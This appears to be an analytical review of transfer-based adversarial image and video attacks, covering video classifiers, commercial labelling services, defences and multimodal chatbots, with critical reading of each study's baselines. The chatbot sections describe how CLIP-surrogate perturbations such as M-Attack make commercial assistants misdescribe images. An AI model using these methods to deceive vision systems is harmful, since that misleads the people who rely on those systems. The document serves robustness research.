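The ensemble adds only 3 to 4 points to what ResNet-101 achieves alone. It helps against NL on Kinetics-400 but hurts against the larger TPN on UCF-101, where success falls from 61.4% to 52.5%. All six targets have 3D ResNet backbones, which probably explains much of ResNet-101's lead over the other surrogates.

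This is a strict and fairly well-controlled cross-domain test. Wei and colleagues trained the target models from scratch on Kinetics-400 before fine-tuning them on UCF-101, so shared ImageNet weights can't explain the transfer. However, they chose the attack's layers and step size by testing on the Kinetics targets, which may have slightly raised the Kinetics scores.

### Do image and video features really match?

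Wei and colleagues explain the transfer by arguing that image and video networks have similar features, so distorting one kind distorts the other. They compared features averaged over 400 Kinetics videos and found them similar "to a certain extent". But they picked the image layers that gave the highest similarity. The features also come after units that set negative values to zero, which raises cosine similarity even between unrelated vectors. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) peak in different places but have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

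They also measured how the frames' features changed during the attack. As the perturbed frames moved away from the clean ones in the image model's features, they also moved away in NL's features, with a Pearson correlation close to 1 between the two trends for all four surrogates. But Pearson correlation ignores the size of a change. If similarity to the clean frames fell from 1 to 0.6 to 0.2 in the image model, but only from 1 to 0.99 to 0.98 in the video model, the correlation would still be exactly 1.

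The measurements are therefore consistent with the explanation but only a weak test of it. The correlation is near 1 for every surrogate, so it can't explain why perturbations made on ResNet-101 succeed 62% of the time on UCF-101 and those made on VGG-16 only 36%.

### Image surrogates against video surrogates

The table compares I2V with attacks made on three video networks, which one might expect to be better surrogates than image models. The UCF-101 success rates for the video-network attacks come from the supplement by Wei and colleagues, and each is averaged over the four targets whose design differs from the surrogate's. The last row gives I2V's average on the same four targets.

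| Attack | NL-101 surrogate | SlowFast-101 surrogate | TPN-101 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 7.7 | 9.2 | 17.1 |
| Temporal translation | 13.6 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| Single gradient step | 29.7 | 40.4 | 53.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues' feature attack | 33.4 | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| I2V with ResNet-101, same targets | 60.1 | 66.1 | 59.9 |

Temporal translation, a method designed for video surrogates, computes gradients on copies of the clip shifted in time. I2V beats it easily but is only 2 points ahead of Zhou and colleagues' feature attack when that attack uses TPN. Much of I2V's advantage may therefore come from attacking features rather than from using an image model.

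The single gradient step also does far better than repeated steps, perhaps partly because any pattern that uses the full perturbation budget does some damage. Wei and colleagues report no noise baseline, so part of I2V's success may have the same cause.

On Kinetics-400, some attacks made on TPN beat I2V after an extra fine-tuning stage. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because Kinetics has richer motion, which TPN captures and image models miss. But TPN was also the best video surrogate for most attacks on UCF-101, so it may be a good surrogate in general.

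In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues*, Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) used DINO, a self-supervised image transformer, as the surrogate for an attack on single-frame features, which cut TimeSformer's accuracy on UCF-101 from 90.6% to 64.9%. An attack made on I3D, a 3D convolutional network trained on Kinetics-400, cut it only to 75.6%. Against a 3D ResNet, the DINO surrogate was about as effective as a TimeSformer surrogate trained on Kinetics-400, with accuracy falling to 43.5% and 42.1% respectively. An attacker therefore seems to lose little by not having a video model.

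### Making neighbouring frames differ

I2V handles each frame separately, which may waste part of the budget. Take a simple filter that looks at two consecutive frames and multiplies them by weights a and b. Perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ change its response by

aδ₁ + bδ₂.

A filter that averages two frames has weights (½, ½), so adding the same pattern δ to both frames changes its response by δ. A filter that detects change between them has weights (−1, 1), so the same pattern cancels out. If the second frame gets −δ instead, the averaging filter's response stays the same and the change detector's response changes by −2δ. Neighbouring frames look alike, so I2V probably gives them similar patterns and mostly affects averaging filters.

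In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) developed a universal perturbation for video using only images. They optimised 32 patterns on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. One part of the loss makes each perturbed photograph's features differ from those of the clean photograph. The other makes the features differ between copies of the same photograph perturbed with neighbouring patterns. The attacker then repeats the 32 patterns for the length of the video.

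With ResNet-101 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the target models misclassified 79.3% of Kinetics-400 videos with the new patterns added, compared with 65.9% for a universal version of I2V. On UCF-101 the rates were 52.0% and 30.5%. These figures appear to include errors the models make without any attack, and the Kinetics models misclassify 28.6% of clean videos. If so, the new patterns lowered Kinetics accuracy from 71.4% to 20.7%, and the I2V version to 34.1%.

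Repeating just two patterns worked about as well as using all 32, which fits the idea that the attack works because the patterns alternate. But there was no random-flicker baseline, so it isn't clear how much the features contribute. Flicker may also make an attack easier to detect. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) suggests checking consistency over time as a defence against its own perturbations.

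In *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wang, Guo and Wang (2023) also disrupt the correlation between frames and report that their attack outperforms a strong attack made on video models.

### When the action depends on motion

Kinetics-400 is a poor test of whether these attacks disrupt motion recognition. According to *Action recognition with spatial-temporal discriminative filter banks* (2019), frame order matters little on Kinetics-400, and an ordinary 2D network is competitive with much more complex 3D ones. Something-Something has classes such as moving an object from left to right and moving it from right to left, which look the same in a single frame. When Kowal and colleagues trained networks on shuffled frames, accuracy fell much more on Something-Something than on Kinetics.

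Naseer and colleagues tested both datasets, and also UCF-101 and HMDB (another action dataset). The table gives accuracy (%) at a budget of 16 with DINO as the surrogate. "Frames only" attacks the features of single frames. "With prompts" also attacks a small add-on that turns each frame into an extra input for the image model. Naseer and colleagues trained it on the target's own dataset.

| Target | Attack | UCF-101 | HMDB | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something |
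|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | None | 90.6 | 59.1 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| TimeSformer | Frames only | 64.9 | 23.1 | 51.8 | 22.6 |
| TimeSformer | With prompts | 45.2 | 7.3 | 35.8 | 15.8 |
| 3D ResNet | None | 79.9 | 45.4 | 60.5 | 26.7 |
| 3D ResNet | Frames only | 43.5 | 16.7 | 27.6 | 13.7 |
| 3D ResNet | With prompts | 32.2 | 10.6 | 18.3 | 12.0 |

The frames-only attack removed half of TimeSformer's accuracy on Something-Something but less than a third on Kinetics-400. If relying on motion made a network safer, the loss should have been smaller on Something-Something. One likely reason for the larger loss is that a network has to compare features between frames to detect motion, and corrupting the features in every frame spoils that comparison, even if the attacker knows nothing about motion.

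This evidence is limited because both targets were much less accurate on Something-Something even before the attack, so more of their correct answers there may have been borderline. The study also has no noise baseline, and it doesn't separate classes that require motion from those recognizable by an object alone.

Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that motion features don't reliably protect a model. SlowFast, whose fast branch captures the most motion, was the hardest design to fool on UCF-101 with a ResNet-101 surrogate, but on Kinetics-400, NL was harder to fool than SlowFast.

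Naseer and colleagues' other tests suggest that the gain from prompts comes from access to the target's training data and labels, rather than from the "dynamic cues" they credit. The large gains appeared only when the attacker had both. When they trained the prompts on Kinetics-400 and attacked UCF-101, TimeSformer's accuracy was 63.2%, barely below the 64.9% without prompts. Prompts trained on Something-Something gave 62.9%. The DINO model with prompts also evidently made little use of the order of events, since it scored 17.4% on Something-Something with the frames in normal order and 17.1% with them shuffled.

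A sharper test would use only action classes that depend on frame order. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes a suitable set, Temporal-50, which has 32 classes from Kinetics-400 and 18 from Something-Something. Its creators chose the classes by comparing how well people recognised the actions in normal and shuffled videos.

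### Video-language models

Newer systems answer questions about a video in words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attacked four of them with a perturbation budget of 16. Plain I2V, with CLIP as the surrogate, succeeded on 35.8% of the questions in the MSVD-QA video dataset that the models had first answered correctly. Their own attack succeeded on 58.0%. It uses BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about still images, and pushes the frames' features away from both their clean values and a caption containing the right answer.

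I2V looks less effective when measured by accuracy than by success rate. On MSVD-QA, the four models' average accuracy fell from 56.0% to 47.8% under I2V and to 26.8% under the new attack. On MSRVTT-QA, I2V had a success rate of 30.2% but lowered accuracy only from 34.8% to 32.6%. The success rate ignores answers that change from wrong to right. One earlier attack had a success rate of 21.5% on Video-LLaMA but left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, so much of I2V's success rate may come from answers that would have changed anyway.

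These models use only some of a video's frames, and the attacker doesn't know which. Huang and colleagues compute a perturbation for about three frames in ten and copy each one to the frames that follow. Without the copying, the attack's success rate drops from 58.0% to 32.7%. Moving the perturbation with the objects in the picture works less well (42.7%) than copying it unchanged.

Other recent attacks use video models as surrogates instead. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) uses VideoMAE, a pretrained video model, to attack systems that find when an action starts and ends. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) makes perturbations on video networks such as TimeSformer and doesn't limit them to a fixed pixel budget. Neither shows what an attacker with only an ImageNet classifier could do to such systems.

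## Do the perturbations work on commercial vision services?

The perturbations often work on commercial services, but published success rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the service, the attack and what counts as a success. In 2019, perturbations made using an ImageNet classifier changed 77% of the top labels from Google's image-labelling service. A much larger study in 2022 found average error rates of only 6% to 23% on four services. Perturbations made using CLIP-type models can also make current chatbots describe a different picture from the one a person sees, though seldom in full detail.

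### What the attacker doesn't know

The owner of a commercial service doesn't publish the network's architecture, size or training data. The service may also resize or compress an image before the network receives it, and unknown resizing alone weakened the retrieval attacks of Tolias and colleagues. The model can change without notice too, so a success rate holds only for the date of the test. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) note that Amazon describes its service as continuing to learn from new data.

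The services' labels are another problem. According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), Baidu's service recognises more than 100,000 categories, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. Services also return several labels per image. Amazon's service labelled a photograph of a baseball as "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). All three are reasonable, but a test based only on the first label would count this as an error.

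Some services do poorly on ImageNet labels even without an attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), accuracy on clean images was 81.3% for Alibaba, 64.3% for Huawei, 48.5% for Baidu and 47.0% for Tencent. A momentum attack lowered the average accuracy from 60.3% to 31.1%. The resulting 69% error rate overstates the attack's success, because the average error rate was already about 40% on clean images.

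### Clarifai, 2016

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested Clarifai, a commercial classifier about which they knew nothing. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and chose an unrelated target label for each by hand. They made one set of targeted images on VGG-16 alone and another on four networks together, minimising

−log Σᵢ αᵢJᵢ(x′),

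where Jᵢ is network i's probability for the target class and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. With four equal weights, an image that completely fools one network but none of the others raises the sum to only 0.25, so the attack has to find changes that work on several networks.

Liu and colleagues judged the labels by eye and found that 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the four-network images received labels unrelated to their real content. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, received labels close to the chosen target. For example, Clarifai labeled an image of a pug, targeted at "sea lion", as "sea seal" and "ocean". Most of the untargeted images also fooled Clarifai, but Liu and colleagues give no figure for them.

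These perturbations were large, with a typical (root-mean-square) pixel change of 23.6 for the VGG-16 set and 30.7 for the four-network set. Under a budget of 16, this figure cannot exceed 16. The four-network set's larger size may explain part of its advantage, but probably not the rise from 2% to 18%, since Gaussian noise never produced a target label on the researchers' own networks.

### Google Cloud Vision, 2019

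Lu and colleagues attacked several of Google's services with dispersion reduction, which flattens the features in a middle layer. They used 100 images per task, a perturbation budget of 16, and no feedback from Google. They took the services' output on clean images as correct, so every clean score in the table is 100. The results date from May 2019 or earlier, since Jia and colleagues published the same figures that month.

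| Surrogate and attack | Label accuracy (%) | Object mAP | Text location (average precision) | Words read correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, momentum | 41 | 42.6 | 38.2 | 15.9 |
| VGG-16, momentum and input diversity | 39 | 36.5 | 29.9 | 16.1 |
| VGG-16, dispersion reduction | 23 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-152, momentum | 37 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-152, momentum and input diversity | 49 | 46.7 | 34.2 | 15.1 |
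| ResNet-152, dispersion reduction | 25 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 9.5 |

The perturbations also made Google's filter for explicit content less accurate.

The perturbations degraded text recognition most, although neither surrogate model was trained to recognize text. Letters consist of fine strokes, so any strong high-frequency pattern might interfere with them, and the test had no noise baseline to rule this out. The competing attacks also ran for only 20 steps. In Lu and colleagues' tests on public detectors, that setting was much weaker than 100 larger steps.

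A rate p measured on n independent images has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 23% of 100 images, the margin is 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%. With VGG-16, dispersion reduction leads its closest rival on labels by 16 points. If the two results came from independent samples, the margin on that difference would be 13 points, so the lead is probably real. With ResNet-152, the lead is 12 points and the margin is again 13. Both attacks used the same images, which probably makes the true margins somewhat smaller. The formula doesn't apply to mAP or the word score, because one picture can contribute several boxes or words.

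Some later tests used even fewer images. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports a lead of at least 5% over other attacks on Baidu's service, but its test used 60 images, so a lead of 5 percentage points would be three images.

### Four platforms and 36,000 images

Mao and colleagues ran a far larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Baidu and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined nine attack algorithms with surrogate models that differed in architecture, depth, pretraining and training data, in 180 settings. They used each setting to perturb the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 adversarial images. A second test of the same size covered gender classification of face photographs on every service except Google's, which doesn't offer it. The perturbation budget was 25.5.

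To score the answers, they listed by hand which of each service's labels were acceptable for each ImageNet class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% on Google and Amazon, or below 10% on Baidu and Aliyun. An attack counted as causing an error if no acceptable label remained, and as matching its target if the remaining labels included one for the class that the surrogate had predicted. One answer could contain both a correct label and the target.

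The first two columns of numbers are averages over all the settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column is from a separate test with random patterns.

| Platform | Errors (%) | Target matched (%) | Errors with random patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

Mao and colleagues made the random patterns by randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 25.5. They redrew each pattern until it fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. These patterns did more damage on every platform than the average gradient-based attack.

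The average is pulled down by attacks such as DeepFool that look for the smallest possible change, and the best combinations did better. Adding up the coefficients that Mao and colleagues fitted for VGG surrogates gives an error rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on Amazon for a single gradient step on VGG-16. Across the four platforms, this attack's error rates are only 5 to 12 percentage points above those of the random patterns. This suggests that at this budget much of the damage comes from the size of the perturbation, although the random patterns aren't a pure noise baseline because the surrogate helped to select them.

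Mao and colleagues also checked whether earlier findings from laboratory models held on the services:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| One gradient step transfers better than many, and Carlini-Wagner transfers worst | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part: rates were low but above zero |
| A larger limit per pixel improves transfer | Held in part: the total (Euclidean) size mattered far more |
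| Simpler surrogates are better | Failed: VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper versions |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed: no architecture was best overall |
| A wider gap between the surrogate's top two raw scores improves transfer | Failed: the gap between probabilities mattered instead |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because a clean photograph might sometimes receive one of the target's labels too. The right baseline is therefore the rate on clean images, not zero.

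Pretraining the surrogate on ImageNet slightly lowered the error rate on objects but raised the rate of target matches. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between surrogate and target is hard to define, because a more similar surrogate should raise both. Among the ResNets, the surrogate's pretraining and training data explained only about 1% of the variation in error rates between settings, while the platform explained 64% and the attack algorithm 24%.

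Newer targeted attacks on label services have much higher reported success rates. *S4ST* (2024) tested 100 images, each with five target labels, on Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu. It succeeded 69.6% of the time with a single ResNet-50 surrogate and 91.7% with several surrogates. An attack counted as a success if the target or a listed equivalent appeared anywhere among the returned labels. Clean images scored 0% on Baidu under the same rule, a control that most of these studies lack. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also accepts the target anywhere in the list but found Google much harder to fool than laboratory models. *S4ST*'s five fixed labels may include some easy targets, which could explain part of the difference.

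### Chatbots that describe pictures

Attacks on commercial multimodal models mostly use CLIP and similar encoders as surrogates. They test transfer to a model whose details are secret and whose output is free text, but like other attacks that use CLIP, they aren't strict tests of cross-domain transfer.

At each step, M-Attack, by Li and colleagues, takes a random crop covering at least half of the perturbed image and moves the crop's embedding towards that of a chosen picture on three CLIP models. Most attacks failed without the cropping. Li and colleagues think cropping helps because it builds up recognisable detail from the chosen picture, while earlier perturbations looked much like uniform noise.

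In early 2025, with a perturbation budget of 16, M-Attack succeeded about as often on GPT-4.5 (95%) and o1 (94%) as on GPT-4o (95%), but less often on Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%). Halving the budget to 8 lowered the success rate to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5.

These rates use the lenient threshold of 0.3 for caption similarity. The judge's instructions describe captions that score from 0.3 to 0.5 as sharing a general theme but not being highly similar. With 1,000 images, the success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5, 39.9% at 0.7 and 5.6% at 0.9. About a quarter of the images therefore counted as successes only because the two captions shared a general theme.

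The judge doesn't seem to give such scores to unrelated pictures, though. AttackVLM, an older and weaker method, scored at most 2% under the same rule and budget. The rule can also miss perturbations that disturb the model without making it describe the chosen picture. When another older attack failed on Gemini 2.0, three quarters of the replies were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

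Some perturbations also work through the ordinary websites. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed panda as a dog and a perturbed pizza as elephants. These are selected examples and don't give a success rate.

### Do later versions resist?

OpenAI's later models resist the original M-Attack better than GPT-4o did, but Anthropic's later models resist it less well than Claude 3.5 did. The table gives the attack's success rates (%).

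| Model | Usual threshold | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.3 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 1.1 |

The figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 come from Li and colleagues' test with 1,000 images. The other figures at the 0.9 threshold come from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which also used 1,000 pairs. Zhao, Li and colleagues reported the figures for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), and presumably kept the threshold of 0.3. The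 studies may have used different pictures and settings, so small differences mean little. But the opposite trends for OpenAI and Anthropic appear at both thresholds.

Claude 3.5's low rate may have been due more to the choice of surrogates than to general robustness. When Li and colleagues removed the one of their three CLIP surrogates that divides images into the largest patches, success fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. A small change in a company's image encoder could plausibly raise or lower such a rate substantially.

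Resistance to an old attack also doesn't guarantee resistance to its successor. Zhao and colleagues noticed that M-Attack's gradients from one crop to the next had almost nothing in common. In a vision transformer, a slight shift of the crop changes the contents of every patch. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from K crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean gradient, the variance of the average is at most

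σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K.

If the deviations are uncorrelated, using ten crops cuts the variance to a tenth. M-Attack-V2 also targets several images similar to the chosen one and uses a different set of surrogates. It raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Other comparisons between versions are mixed too. *On Success and Simplicity*, whose attack alters both the image and its caption, finds the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 ones. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* succeeded on 69.2% of images against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

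Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to help models resist the perturbations. M-Attack did about as well on o1 as on GPT-4o, and FRA-Attack, from the frequency-domain paper, passed the 0.9 threshold on 15.0% of images with the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.1% with the ordinary version. Li and colleagues suggest that each reasoning version shares its vision components with its ordinary counterpart and reasons only in text, so its reasoning starts from features that the perturbation has already changed.

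Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, introduce an attack that matches groups of patches as well as the overall embedding, and varies the image's brightness and colour balance as it runs. It also gives more weight to the surrogates on which the perturbed image is moving towards the chosen picture fastest. They report that it consistently outperforms earlier attacks on both open and commercial models.

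## How much success survives newer architectures and defences?

At a perturbation budget of 16, generators trained against convolutional networks also fool many transformers, though the rates vary widely. They raise the error rate of the best-hardened networks by only about 4 percentage points. Results conflict for defences that clean the image before classifying it. Nearly all the surrogates and targets in these tests are ImageNet models, so the tests measure the effect of architecture and defences within a single domain.

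### Transformers as targets

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16, using ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. The table gives success rates (%) for repeated gradient steps and for two generators, Naseer and colleagues' relativistic one (usually associated with paintings) and Nakka and Salzmann's feature-based one. The last four targets are transformers.

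| Target | Gradient steps | Relativistic generator | Feature generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 95.9 | 98.8 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 38.3 | 53.5 |
| PiT | 11.7 | 44.6 | 69.7 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 68.7 | 94.1 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 91.6 | 98.4 |

These rates include the targets' ordinary errors, but those can explain little of the generators' success on ViT, where gradient steps and ordinary errors together reach only 7.5%. Visformer, which mixes convolutions with attention, is the easiest transformer to fool, and the plain ViT is the hardest. Similarity to the surrogate may explain this, but the four networks also differ in other ways.

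Success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Wu and colleagues trained the relativistic generator and BIA, the cosine-loss attack, against several surrogates and compared them with their own attack, dSVA, at a budget of 10. The table shows average fooling rates (%) over six convolutional networks and five transformers.

| Attack and surrogate | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
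|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, VGG-19 | 69.8 | 20.6 |
| Relativistic, DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 41.0 |
| Relativistic, ViT | 84.7 | 63.6 |
| BIA, VGG-19 | 79.7 | 23.5 |
| BIA, ViT | 34.5 | 13.2 |
| dSVA, two self-supervised ViTs | 91.7 | 63.6 |

Switching from VGG-19 to a ViT surrogate triples the relativistic generator's success on transformers and also improves it on convolutional networks. Much of the transformers' apparent resistance therefore comes from using the wrong surrogate. With a ViT surrogate, the generator's 2019 loss does as well as dSVA on transformers, and dSVA does better only on convolutional networks. But BIA does badly with the same ViT, so a transformer surrogate doesn't suit every loss.

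### Five defences

The benchmark also includes five defended models. NRP is Naseer and colleagues' image-cleaning network from 2020. The numbers are again success rates (%).

| Defence | How it works | Gradient steps | Relativistic | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels | 39.7 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | Classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common answer | 26.2 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
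| HGD | Uses a trained network to remove the perturbation | 5.9 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| NRP | Uses a network trained on feature attacks to remove the perturbation | 42.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| DiffPure | Adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator | 8.7 | 32.5 | 26.0 |

Targeted generators succeed much less often. M3D, the strongest of the three in the benchmark, produces the requested label on 32.5% of images with ViT and 80.2% with HGD, but on 3.5% or less with the other four defences. Ordinary errors rarely produce the requested label, so these low rates are easier to interpret than the untargeted ones.

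### What the attacks add to ordinary errors

Nearly every attack in the benchmark scores about 40% against the adversarially trained model, whether or not it transfers well elsewhere. This suggests that most of the score is the model's error on clean images. Wang and colleagues don't report that error, but one weak generator scores only 38.4%. Since attacks rarely correct more mistakes than they cause, the clean error is probably no higher than about 38%. If it is close to 38%, the relativistic generator adds about 4 percentage points and the feature generator about 3.

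Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, report the missing baseline, the error on clean images, for a similar set of defences. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and 5,000 images that ordinary convolutional networks classified correctly. Subtracting the clean-image error from each success rate shows how many percentage points each attack adds.

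| Defence | Clean error (%) | PGD adds | Relativistic adds | Feature adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 22.2 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| The same, with feature denoising | 18.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean limit | 23.0 | 38.2 | 50.2 | 44.7 |
| PubDef | 4.6 | 44.1 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| NRP | 9.8 | 69.1 | −5.9 | 4.5 |
| DiffPure | 8.3 | 4.8 | 53.7 | 20.6 |

The first row confirms the suspicion about the benchmark. Errors the model makes without any attack account for all of PGD's 22.1% raw success rate and most of the relativistic generator's 26.0%.

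Adversarial training can hold up well beyond the budget it was designed for. The benchmark takes its adversarial training method from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which trained ImageNet models to resist budgets of 2 and 4. PubDef, by contrast, was trained for a budget of 4 on adversarial images made on 24 public models, and it fails almost completely at 16. The model in the third row of the table also fails. It was trained against perturbations limited in Euclidean length rather than in change per pixel.

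Hardened networks are less resistant when the surrogate is also modified. RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate, succeeds 62.0% of the time against Zhao and colleagues' first hardened model, about 40 points above the model's clean error. Another attack, DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match how images of each class are distributed. In the benchmark, DRA reaches 70.8% against adversarial training, 85.7% against randomised smoothing and 75.3% against DiffPure. The generators' failure on hardened models therefore reflects their ordinary surrogates as much as the defence.

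### Smoother patterns for hardened networks

The paintings generator did much better against the adversarially trained networks in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, with fooling rates of 65% to 75% at a budget of 16. Those networks came from ensemble adversarial training, which, like PubDef, uses adversarial images made partly on other networks. On a different, larger set of images, the generator raised their error rates by only 33 to 39 points. That increase doesn't count ordinary errors or changes from one wrong label to another.

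Smoothing the generator's output with a small Gaussian blur before clipping raised the fooling rates on the hardened networks to between 76% and 85%. The same blur slightly weakened the attack on ordinary networks. On ResNet-152, for instance, the fooling rate fell from 98.9% to 93.6%. A larger blur weakened the attack on both kinds of network.

Training the generator for longer had the opposite effect, strengthening the attack on an ordinary network and weakening it on the hardened version. The perturbations were smoother early in training and later developed strong local patterns. Naseer and colleagues think the generator converges on perturbations that hardened networks have learned to resist. Both results also fit the simpler idea that hardened networks are more sensitive to smooth patterns. Under either explanation, the attacker has to know which kind of target to expect. Naseer and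 colleagues stopped training early when they attacked hardened networks.

The paper also overstates its lead over the best per-image attack on hardened networks by describing a relative gain of 86.5% as absolute. The average fooling rate rose from 43.8% to 81.7%, an absolute gain of 37.9 points.

### Does cleaning the image help?

The relativistic generator succeeds against NRP 70.8% of the time in Wang and colleagues' benchmark but only 3.9% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Against DiffPure, its success rate is lower in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, at 32.5% compared with 62.0%. The results also differ for an undefended ViT, which the generator fools 38.3% of the time in one study and 82.1% in the other.

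Zhao and colleagues attribute their results to the kind of perturbation each defence was designed to remove. NRP was trained to remove smooth, large-scale patterns like those that generators produce, so it stops generators but not PGD. DiffPure removes fine-grained noise, so it stops PGD but misses many of the generators' patterns. This explanation fits their own table, but in the benchmark NRP stops neither main generator.

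Differences in set-up probably explain much of the conflict. The generators' training images and the classifiers behind the defences may have differed. Wang and colleagues note that newer pretrained ResNet weights in PyTorch's image library are more robust than older ones. A published success rate against a purifier is therefore hard to apply to any other system.

NRP's negative entry in the table is also odd. It means that after NRP cleaned the images, the classifier made fewer mistakes on those perturbed by the relativistic generator than on those that had never been perturbed. A purifier trained to remove perturbations might damage images that have none.

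Zhao and colleagues conclude that simple pre-processing defences, such as reducing the number of colour levels, are generally useless, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. PGD succeeded on 98% to 100% of images with these defences in place, but on only 44% to 80% against undefended convolutional networks other than the surrogate. The defended classifier was therefore probably the surrogate itself, which would make this close to a white-box test.

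### How visible are the perturbations?

Generator perturbations are easier to see than those from plain PGD at the same budget, partly because they use more of it. Zhao and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to a typical pixel change of

r = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20).

With a budget of 16, r is about 10 for PGD and nearly 16 for the relativistic generator. The table also gives LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a neural network's features; a lower value means the images are more alike. The last two columns are success rates (%).

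| Attack | Budget | Typical change | LPIPS | DenseNet-121 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16 | 10.0 | 0.175 | 79.6 | 21.2 |
| Momentum | 16 | 14.6 | 0.290 | 85.7 | 31.4 |
| Input diversity | 16 | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.0 | 36.9 |
| Relativistic generator | 16 | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2 | 82.1 |
| Feature generator | 16 | 13.7 | 0.250 | 99.6 | 72.5 |
| Input diversity | 8 | 5.4 | 0.062 | 91.6 | 20.7 |
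| Relativistic generator | 8 | 7.7 | 0.103 | 45.4 | 15.9 |
| Feature generator | 8 | 7.4 | 0.095 | 93.5 | 22.9 |

Generators are not always more visible than per-image attacks, since momentum, a per-image attack, scores worse on LPIPS than the feature generator. Comparing attacks at equal budgets is also a little unfair to generators, because the feature generator at a budget of 8 is both less visible and more successful than PGD at 16. But input diversity at 8 is even less visible and nearly as successful. The generators' real advantage in this table is against ViT at a budget of 16, and most of it disappears when the budget is halved.

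Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students familiar with adversarial examples to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images. The students rated the generators' images lowest in visual quality. The images came from only ten photographs, and the students only compared altered images with each other, so the study doesn't measure how often an ordinary viewer would notice that a single image had been altered.

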